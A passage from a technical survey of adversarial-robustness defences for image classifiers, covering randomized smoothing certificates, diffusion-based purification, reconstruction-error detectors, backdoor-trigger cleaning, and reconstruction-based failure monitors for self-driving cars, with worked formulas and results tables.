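This method is called randomized smoothing, and most later work uses the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. With a denoiser, it has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the received image x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the denoiser on every copy.
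3. Classify every denoised copy.
4. Output the label with the most votes.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label, A, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The majority label is then the same for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left.

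Suppose σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. This radius is less than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A vote of 99% to 1% would give a radius of 0.58, and a vote of 60% to 40% only 0.06.

### Why it holds for any attacker

With two labels, A and B, the system labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A. These copies form a cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ but can't change its shape. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labelled A can't change much.

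To find out how much, imagine that the attacker could also choose the classifier, as long as it still labelled a share p_A of the original cloud A. The most damaging choice is to assign B to the places where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. These are all the points beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. A's share of the vote after the move is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

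which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_B = 1 − p_A, this limit equals R. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.2 could reduce A's share from 90% to 68% at worst, and one of size 0.32 could reduce it to about half.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or the denoiser, so it holds whether or not gradients are hidden, and even if the attacker knows the weights. The direction of δ doesn't matter because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions. However, the attacker must not be able to predict the noise. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

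Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They set p_B to 1 − p_A and abstain if the limit is not above one half. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1% per image. This version is cautious because, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the formula with a separate p_B can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. For example, a p_A of 45% and a p_B of 20% give a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25.

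Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### What the denoiser restores

Randomized smoothing works badly with a non-robust classifier because the classifier wasn't trained on images with so much added noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 14, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The table gives certified accuracy for ResNet classifiers.

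| System | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Ordinary classifier with denoiser | 56% | 41% | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 21% | 52% | 39% |

Without a denoiser, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier labeled about 10% of unaltered images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. The denoiser recovered nearly all of the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but much less on ImageNet.

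Unlike the cleaners in earlier defences, this denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, which it was trained to do. The defence relies on the vote to counter the attack, and Salman and colleagues state that their denoisers are not meant to remove it.

On CIFAR-10, they trained their best denoiser to make the classifier give each denoised image the label it gave the clean original, a method similar to that of Liao and colleagues. Training on squared pixel error gave lower certified accuracy. The first method requires access to the classifier's weights. When they used other classifiers as stand-ins, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41% to 20% on CIFAR-10, but only from 33% to 31% on ImageNet.

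### Using an existing diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. They found the step t at which (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t = σ², multiplied the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t, and ran the model once to estimate the clean picture. The σ in this formula is on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which is twice as wide, so 0.25 becomes 0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.8. The classifiers were large networks that, on their own, correctly label 97.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 88.6% of ImageNet images.

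| Dataset, σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 0% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 77.0% | 65.8% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 32.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 82.8% | – | 71.1% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 77.1% | – | 67.8% | – | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 60.0% | – | 50.0% | – | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

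The 71.1% on ImageNet was 14 points above the best earlier certified result at that radius, and more than twice Salman and colleagues' result. Part of that gain comes from a stronger classifier. But even with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, compared with 41% for the earlier denoiser. The exact-gradient attacks on DiffPure left 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same L2 size. A better attack could still lower that figure, but it couldn't lower the certified 63.0%.

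The zeros in the table come from the number of copies. If all 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture get the same label, this only establishes that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8 at σ = 0.25. In practice, larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Eventually, adding noise shrinks the radius, because the winning label's share of the vote falls enough to outweigh the larger σ. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.0.

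Carlini and colleagues found that denoising in one step usually worked better than the full sequence of random steps, which can turn the object into a different one. A multi-step method without randomness did even better. At σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

They also tested whether a diffusion model denoises better than a network trained at one noise level, like a standard denoising autoencoder. On images with noise added at σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate after denoising by a network trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate after denoising by one trained on the full range of noise levels. Accuracy was 16.2% with a network trained only at σ = 0.25, so a single-level denoiser has to be trained at a level close to that of the added noise.

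### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent gains in certified accuracy have come mostly from retraining the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, argue that the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise make its outputs differ from the images an ordinary classifier was trained on. They search for noise that leads to especially misleading outputs and fine-tune the classifier on those outputs. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. Both teams compared their systems on ImageNet with the method of Carlini and colleagues.

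| Test | System | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia, 100 images | Diffusion model, unchanged classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Hedayatnia, 100 images | Diffusion model, fine-tuned classifier | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Lei, 500 images | Diffusion model, unchanged classifier | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Lei, 500 images | Single network | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

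The 74% comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points. Even so, the gains suggest that certified accuracy is a good deal lower when the classifier is left unchanged, as Lin found for accuracy on ordinary noise.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level σ separately for each image, since no single level works well at both small and large radii. An attacker might try to change that choice, so a second smoothed network makes it and has its own certified radius. The guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, and it added about 60% to the computation.

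Certification is slow. On the same hardware, Lei and colleagues needed 3 minutes 52 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with a diffusion model and 10,000 copies, and 6 seconds with the smaller version of their own network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the original method at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from approximating the effect of the noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion systems but performs worse than they do on ImageNet.

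The main alternative is a network whose output provably can't change faster than its input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion weights. Its certificates have no chance of error and need no vote, but on ImageNet its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is only 22.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 41.0%. It also requires a specially built classifier.

### How little a radius covers

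An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising each one by a single brightness level out of 255, which nobody would notice, changes the picture by 1.5 in L2 size. The standard L∞ budget of 4/255 allows L2 changes of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the tables. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against an L∞ attack only if the attack changes each value by at most about a third of one brightness level.

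Natural corruption usually lies far outside these radii. Fog that shifts the values by 0.1 on average has an L2 size of at least 39, and even very faint Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 has a size of about 3.9. The vote may still produce the right label for such pictures, especially noisy ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A certificate for a foggy picture guarantees only that very similar pictures get the same label.

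The system can also abstain from labelling an image. Labelling an image without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it does, and 100 copies took 0.15 seconds in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test. But the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than these methods provide.

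### Stable votes and reconstruction error

The guarantee comes entirely from the vote. The system never calculates a reconstruction error, and the theorem would still hold with any other function in place of the denoiser. A system that labelled everything "truck" would have an unlimited radius on every image. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues against ranking systems by their average radius because a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large one.

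The vote can protect an image even when the reconstruction error does not reveal an attack. Suppose a perfect denoiser recovers the original CIFAR-10 image from every noisy copy made with σ = 0.25. The reconstruction error is about 13.86 per copy, almost all from the added noise, and varies by about 0.18 between copies. An attack of L2 size 0.5 raises the error by only about 0.01.

A designer could also smooth the detector by running it on the noisy copies and taking a vote on whether to flag the image. But if that detector passes an unaltered image with a certified radius of 0.5, it must also pass every attacked version of the image within that distance. A detector instead needs a guarantee that it will flag any perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Research has paid less attention to this guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis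 with Certification* (2026) describes existing work on certification as focused mainly on classifiers that keep their predictions correct.

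## Experiments on using the error to decide whether and how strongly to clean

Unlike randomized smoothing, a system that calculates the reconstruction error can use it to choose what happens to the image next. There are four main policies:

- Reject flagged images and classify the rest without cleaning.
- Clean every image.
- Clean only the flagged images.
- Classify each image with and without cleaning, and blend the two predictions.

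MagNet combines the first two, since it rejects flagged images and cleans all the others.

### Expected accuracy

The best policy depends on how common altered images are. Let π be their share of all images. Let f be the share of ordinary images that the detector flags, and t the share of altered ones. The classifier's accuracy without cleaning is a on ordinary images and b on altered ones, and with cleaning it is a′ and b′. If flags are independent of whether the classifier is right, cleaning only the flagged images gives an expected accuracy of

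(1 − π)[(1 − f)a + f·a′] + π[(1 − t)b + t·b′].

Setting f and t to 0 gives the accuracy of doing nothing, and setting both to 1 gives the accuracy of cleaning everything.

This example uses the invented values π = 0.05, f = 0.01, t = 0.6, a = 0.906, a′ = 0.89, b = 0.2 and b′ = 0.7.

| Policy | Correct label | Wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Reject flagged images | 85.6% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
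| Clean everything | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Clean flagged images | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |

Cleaning everything is better than doing nothing when π(b′ − b) is greater than (1 − π)(a − a′), which with these values means when more than about 3.1% of images are altered. Cleaning only flagged images is better than doing nothing at a much lower rate, about one altered image in 1,900, because the detector concentrates the cleaning on images likely to need it. Above about 7.3%, cleaning everything is the best of the three policies that label every image, because the altered images the detector misses then outweigh the 1.6 points lost by cleaning ordinary ones.

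Rejecting flagged images gives the fewest wrong labels but also the fewest correct ones. The classifier would label about three quarters of the flagged images correctly after cleaning here, so rejecting them makes sense only if a wrong label is more than about four times as bad as a rejection.

The formula doesn't cover blending the predictions for the original and cleaned images. A blend's accuracy depends on how often both predictions are wrong on the same image. DDA averaged the two predictions and showed that a blend can be more accurate than either one alone. Blending needs no threshold, but it requires cleaning every image.

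### Are flags independent of correctness?

Reconstruction error is probably not a good way to decide which adversarial images to clean. In Meng's tests, the cleaner repaired low-confidence attacks that the detectors often missed, but it couldn't repair the high-confidence attacks that the detectors caught. Cleaning only the flagged images would therefore apply the cleaner to the attacks it handles worst.

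Suppose cleaning gives the right label for 70% of altered images overall, but for only 50% of the flagged ones and all of the unflagged ones. The expected accuracy of cleaning only flagged images then falls from 88.6% to 88.0%, just below that of cleaning everything. MagNet's rule looks sensible in this case because it rejects flagged images, which are harder to repair, and cleans the rest, including altered images that the detector missed.

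With natural corruption, detectors may instead be better at catching the damage that cleaning repairs best. The detectors that Yamaç and colleagues tested caught added noise almost perfectly but did badly on blur, and DDA repairs noise best. A system that cleaned only flagged images would clean the noisy ones and leave many of the blurred ones alone, which could work better than the formula predicts.

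### Setting the noise level for each image

A diffusion purifier can also use the error to decide how much noise to add, instead of making a yes-or-no choice. Sun and colleagues' version, sample-specific score-aware noise injection (SSNI), uses the size of the score, which for an ideal denoiser is the reconstruction error divided by σ². Measuring the score at a single noise level was unreliable, raising accuracy on unaltered images but lowering it on attacked ones. SSNI therefore averages the score over a range of low noise levels before measuring its size, S(x).

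The number of noise steps for an image is then

N(x) = (N₀ + c) ÷ (1 + exp(−(S(x) − m)/τ)).

Here N₀ is the purifier's usual fixed number of steps, m is the average of S over 5,000 clean images, and τ controls how sharply the number of steps rises with S. The constant c lets suspicious images get more than N₀ steps. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, N₀ is 100 and τ is 20. With c = 0, an image whose S equals m gets 50 steps, one whose S is 40 above m gets 88, and one whose S is 40 below m gets 12.

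Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three purifiers, including GDMP, which pulls the picture back towards the input during denoising. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the attacker knew the rule for setting the noise.

| Dataset and purifier | Unaltered, fixed noise | Unaltered, SSNI | Attacked, fixed noise | Attacked, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.7% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
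| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.5% | 94.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim | 90.1% | 93.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.2% | 70.3% | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.2% | 75.1% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet, Lee and Kim | 70.2% | 72.7% | 42.5% | 43.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose in every row, by between 0.9 and 3.6 points. Gains in accuracy under attack were largest for GDMP, the weakest purifier. For the two stronger purifiers on CIFAR-10, these gains were under a point and no larger than the variation between runs. Each figure comes from only 512 images. The attack also took its gradients from a stand-in for the cleaning process, so true robust accuracy may be lower throughout.

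SSNI's clearest benefit is therefore a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered images, because it adds less noise to them. In tests on agents, covered in the next section, estimating the noise level from the input also did not improve robustness.

The extra computation raised DiffPure's time per image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet, the latter an increase of about 60%. Sun and colleagues call it lightweight, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet.

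### Cleaning only the batches that look attacked

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD* (also titled *One Stone, Two Birds*), tested the third policy directly. Their detector doesn't use reconstruction error and doesn't judge images one at a time. It compares a batch of 100 incoming images with a batch of images known to be clean, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

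MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 · average k(x, z).

The function k measures the similarity of two images, partly from the classifier's internal activations. The first average covers pairs of incoming images, the second covers pairs of clean images, and the third covers pairs with one of each. If the two batches come from the same source, the three terms roughly cancel. If MMD² is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, every image in the batch goes through a denoiser first.

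Testing a batch of images together can detect a change too weak to detect in one image. Suppose an attack raises some normally distributed measurement by 0.3 standard deviations. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on one image would catch the attack about 2% of the time, while a test on the average of 100 attacked images would catch it about 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to combine detection with cleaning. They prove that the classifier's error rate on attacked images is at most its error rate on clean images plus the L1 divergence between the two distributions. An attacker who makes attacked images indistinguishable from clean ones as a group therefore can't raise the error rate. However, the divergence ranges from 0 to 2, and the bound is useless once it exceeds 1. Even tiny perturbations can make the two distributions almost perfectly separable,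 which brings the divergence close to 2. The detector also estimates the MMD instead of this divergence, and does so from a small sample.

The denoiser is a U-net like the one Liao and colleagues used. It trains on attacked images with added Gaussian noise. Its training loss combines the fixed classifier's loss with the MMD between the denoiser's outputs and clean images. On CIFAR-10, the system scored 94.2% on unaltered images and 67.5% under an informed attack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design in the comparison scored 87.5% and 63.4%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the system scored 78.6% and 53.9% with ResNet-50, while DiffPure scored 71.5% and 38.7%.

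These results come from batches that were either entirely clean or entirely attacked. When Zhang and colleagues mixed clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in the same batch, accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the attacked share rose to 30%, because the detector often judged the whole batch clean. Above 30%, the detector usually flagged the batch, and accuracy fell gradually to about 70%.

Batches that mix altered and ordinary images are a serious problem for this design. If one image in 1,000 is altered, only about 0.5% of 100-image batches contain more than one. The classifier probably has almost no defense against an attacker who submits a single altered image among 99 ordinary ones. The system also has to wait for enough images to arrive, and its accuracy is unstable with batches smaller than about 100.

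Another weakness of the informed attack, as printed, is that each step moves the images in the direction that raises the sum of the MMD and 0.01 times the classifier's loss. An attacker who wanted the batch to pass as clean would lower the MMD, so the 67.5% may be well above the system's true robust accuracy.

### Editing the image until its error falls

A cleaner can also treat the reconstruction error as something to reduce. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, keep the received image and edit its pixels, rather than replacing it with the autoencoder's output. Each step changes the image x to

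x − α∇‖x − r(x)‖²,

where α is the step size. The classifier then receives the edited image, which usually keeps more detail than the reconstruction does.

The two-coordinate example from the theory section shows why this can help. The squared error is (0.0099u)² + (0.8v)², so each step shrinks v at about 6,500 times the rate it shrinks u. The attacked image, at v = −0.3, still had the wrong label after one pass through the denoiser. Repeated steps bring v close to zero and hardly move u from 0.2, which restores the correct label. But they also remove v from every ordinary image, which is harmful if v carries information about the label.

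To limit that harm, Kalaria and colleagues tried a version that edits an image only while its error is above the average for clean training images. It works like the third policy with a gradual correction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows only the classifier.

| Treatment | Unaltered | Repeated gradient steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
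| Autoencoder's output | 79.0% | 36.7% | 35.1% |
| 12 editing steps | 87.9% | 63.2% | 62.1% |
| 18 editing steps | 84.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Editing only while the error is above average | 90.7% | 70.2% | 68.9% |
| The same, with random noise at each step | 90.8% | 72.9% | 70.8% |

More steps repaired more attacked images but damaged more unaltered ones. Stopping at the average error recovered most of the accuracy on unaltered images and kept nearly all of the protection. By the formula above, passing every image through the autoencoder beats doing nothing against the repeated-step attack only if at least 31% of images are attacked, or about 6% for the version in the last row.

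The benefit was smaller on the other datasets. On MNIST, accuracy under attack by repeated gradient steps rose from 91.2% with the autoencoder's output to 95.1% with editing. On ImageNet, with a larger autoencoder, accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.9% with the output and 91.4% after 15 editing steps, while accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. Kalaria and colleagues counted an ImageNet label as correct if it was among the classifier's ten best guesses, so these figures aren't comparable with the other ImageNet results in this report.

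An attacker can also exploit the rule of stopping at the average error. In the two-coordinate example, editing the image attacked at v = −0.3 would stop at about v = −0.05, where the label is still wrong. An attacker who chose v = −0.05 from the start would get the wrong label without triggering any editing.

Kalaria and colleagues tested an informed attack designed to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the reconstruction error low. It changed the images mostly around edges, where the reconstruction error is less sensitive to changes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 50.7% with their best version of editing and 27.5% with the autoencoder's output. Under a second informed attack, which used the autoencoder as a stand-in for the editing process, accuracy was 68.0% and 19.9%, respectively.

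They count it as an advantage that an attacker can't easily differentiate through the editing. Given the work on hidden gradients, this difficulty is more a reason to distrust the 50.7% than a strength of the method. Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attacks broke a purifier that uses far more steps.

### Minimising the expected error under noise

There is a deeper problem with minimising the plain error, which is also zero in the valleys between the density's peaks. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, address this by adding noise before measuring the error. Their objective is

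R(x) = (1/σ²) · average of ‖x − r\*(x + σξ)‖²,

where ξ is a fresh list of standard Gaussian noise values and r\* is the ideal denoiser. A good image should be one that the denoiser recovers from its own noisy copies.

By Tweedie's formula, r\*(x + σξ) = x + σξ + σ²s(x + σξ), where s is the score. Substituting this gives

R(x) = average of ‖ξ + σs(x + σξ)‖².

The square has three parts. The average of ‖ξ‖² is d, the number of values in the image. The average of σ²‖s‖² is close to its value at x. In the cross term, 2σξ·s(x + σξ), the constant part of the score averages to zero, which leaves the part that changes with the noise. For small σ, the result is

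R(x) = d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr ∇s(x) + O(σ³).

The first term is the same for every image. The second is the squared plain reconstruction error divided by σ². The third adds up the curvature of the log-density in all directions, which is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a valley. Minimising R therefore favours peaks over valleys, which minimising the plain error can't do.

In the earlier two-cluster example, the plain error is nearly zero at both the midpoint and the cluster centres. With σ = 0.05, R is about 2.9 at the midpoint and 0.89 at a centre.

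PurSAMERE searches for a low value of R near the received image, working through 232 noise levels from strong to faint. At each level, it does the following:

1. Estimate R and its gradient from four noisy copies of the current image.
2. Move a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises R fastest, and measure the gradient there.
3. Return to the current image and use that second gradient to take a step that lowers R.
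4. If the result is too far from the received image, move it back to within a fixed L2 radius.

The uphill move in the second step is called sharpness-aware minimisation. It steers the search away from narrow dips in R, which are more likely to come from errors in the trained score network than from real peaks in the density.

The noise values are fixed in advance and the attacker knows them, so the whole cleaner is deterministic and there is no need to decide how many random runs a fair test should use. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255.

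| Search radius | Unaltered | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

A larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points and raises it against the informed attacker by almost 21. Some loss on unaltered images is expected, because a peak in the density needn't be a typical member of the right class. In the two-coordinate example, the only peak is (0, 0), which lies exactly on the classifier's boundary. An unlimited search would move every image there and erase the information the classifier needs.

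Hoang and colleagues prove that minimising R recovers a nearby peak as σ approaches zero, but only for an idealised score network and a peak well inside the search region. They compare their 69.1% with earlier DiffPure results under deterministic attacks, which range from 5% to 17%, or up to 39% after retraining with ADDT.

The 69.1% result is less impressive because the classifier was trained on both original and cleaned images, so the result doesn't show how well the method would protect an existing classifier. Lin's results on noisy photographs suggest that this kind of retraining can make a large difference.

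The attack also used approximate gradients. It ran the real cleaner to get each cleaned image, but calculated the next step as if any change in the cleaner's input produced an identical change in its output. This shortcut can make a defense seem much more robust than it is, as it did for DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues' system likewise scored higher under an attack of this type (87.1%) than under their main attack (67.5%).

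Hoang and colleagues also ran the attack for 200 steps instead of 20 on 1,000 images. Accuracy fell only to 67.9%, but adding steps doesn't correct a misleading attack direction. In comparing PurSAMERE with DiffPure, they report an L2 figure for DiffPure that matches the one Dou and colleagues attribute to exact-gradient attacks, so it seems DiffPure was tested harder than PurSAMERE.

### Low error without the right label

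A backdoor attack directly tests whether lowering the reconstruction loss restores the label. The attacker tampers with the network itself so that it behaves normally unless an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch. When the trigger is present, the network assigns the image to a class the attacker chose.

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to clean such images using DeDe, a reconstruction-based backdoor detector. DeDe's decoder fills in the hidden parts of an image using the visible parts and the tampered network's code for the whole image. Chen and colleagues kept the network and decoder fixed and adjusted only the code to lower the reconstruction loss. The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet pictures after 100 adjustments at different step sizes.

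| Step size | Unaltered images labelled correctly | Triggered images labelled correctly | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 88.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.7% | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 66.9% | 0.2% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Steps large enough to defeat the attack also ruined the code for unaltered images. Across all the step sizes and numbers of steps that Chen and colleagues tried on this network, at most 0.2% of triggered images got the right label. On two tampered versions of CLIP, at most 1.7% did.

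DeDe did much better as a detector, with an average AUROC of 0.78 over seven backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loss can disrupt the attacker's label but contains no information about the correct code. The loss also compares the decoder's output with the received image, including the trigger, so a code that describes the trigger well can have a low loss.

Unlike in the other experiments in this section, the cleaner edited the network's internal code instead of the image, the network itself was compromised, and the alteration was a patch, which is a much larger change than a perturbation of 8/255. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Kalaria and colleagues measured on small perturbations, but it shows that a lower reconstruction loss alone is not evidence that the label is right.

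Chen and colleagues had more success when they gave the cleaner another source of information. Their own method passes the same image through two trusted networks and uses their codes to guide the denoising of the suspect network's code. Over the seven attacks, it labelled 66.5% of triggered images correctly on average, compared with 0.6% without a defence, and it didn't lower accuracy on unaltered images. But in a test with four trusted networks, it labelled no triggered images correctly once the attacker had compromised all four.

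## Tests close to real use

Benchmark photographs usually show one object, and the classifier only has to name it. A working system receives a long stream of images, nearly all unaltered, and has to act on them in time. Several studies have run tests closer to these conditions, though most still use simulators or prepared datasets.

### Warning of a self-driving car's failures

SelfOracle uses reconstruction error on a self-driving car's front-camera images to warn of failures. Stocco and Calzana (2019) introduced the monitor in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) presented the work at a software engineering conference. They trained autoencoders on images of normal driving in a simulator. The monitor averages the error over recent images so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. To set alarm thresholds for target false positive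 rates of 5% and 1%, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving.

Three driving networks then drove three tracks while the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With a variational autoencoder and the 5% target, SelfOracle caught 77.0% of 526 failures. The false positive rate was 4.6% in normal conditions and 11.9% in the altered ones. With a 1% target, it caught 55.9%, with false positive rates of 0.2% and 5.2%. (The 2019 paper's introduction gives a 1% false alarm rate alongside the 77%, which its own results table doesn't support.)

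These rates apply to three-second stretches of driving, so 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute on a normal drive. The stricter setting would give about one every 25 minutes but miss 44% of the failures. The autoencoder's design also mattered a lot. A convolutional version caught only 3.6% of failures at the 5% target, but its AUROC was still 0.864, so much of the problem came from the threshold.

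In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared SelfOracle with an ensemble of ten driving networks, which raises an alarm when the networks disagree about the steering. The results are averages over warnings one to three seconds ahead.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle: failures caught | SelfOracle: alarms that were correct | Ensemble: failures caught | Ensemble: alarms that were correct |
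|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% | 72% | 100% | 42% |
| Moderate rain, fog or snow | 84% | 44% | 92% | 96% |
| Faulty driving network, sunny weather | 57% | 65% | 95% | 100% |

SelfOracle did worst when the fault was in the driving network, because the road looked normal. It caught 82% of those failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. The reconstruction error probably didn't rise until the car had drifted somewhere unusual.

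In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) described a third monitor, which looks for unusual patterns in the parts of the image that influence the driving network. They reported that it predicted 98% of failures. In the later comparison it caught 88%, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested SelfOracle on Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, in a more detailed simulator. The task was to flag frames within three seconds of a collision. With a 5% target, SelfOracle flagged 30.6% of these frames in a highway scenario and 52.5% at an intersection. With a 1% target, it flagged 8.3% and 23.5%. Their own monitor, which uses signals from inside the driving system, flagged 47.0% and 76.3% at the 5% target.

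SelfOracle warned of 97.3% of the highway collisions when a single flagged frame counted as a warning, but only 12.0% when Cheng and colleagues required ten flagged frames in a row. The single-frame rule would also produce false warnings, since the highway runs averaged about 550 frames and a 5% false positive rate would flag around 28 frames in a safe run of that length.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) has the test with the most realistic images, which are scenes rebuilt from recordings of real drives. The driving model was Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that outputs its reasoning as text along with a planned path. Human annotators judged 9 of 100 plans unsafe. SelfOracle with a one-layer autoencoder flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. With a variational autoencoder, it flagged none of the unsafe plans and 3 of the safe ones. The best monitor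 in the study, which compared the model's stated reasoning with its path, flagged 7 unsafe plans and 18 safe ones.

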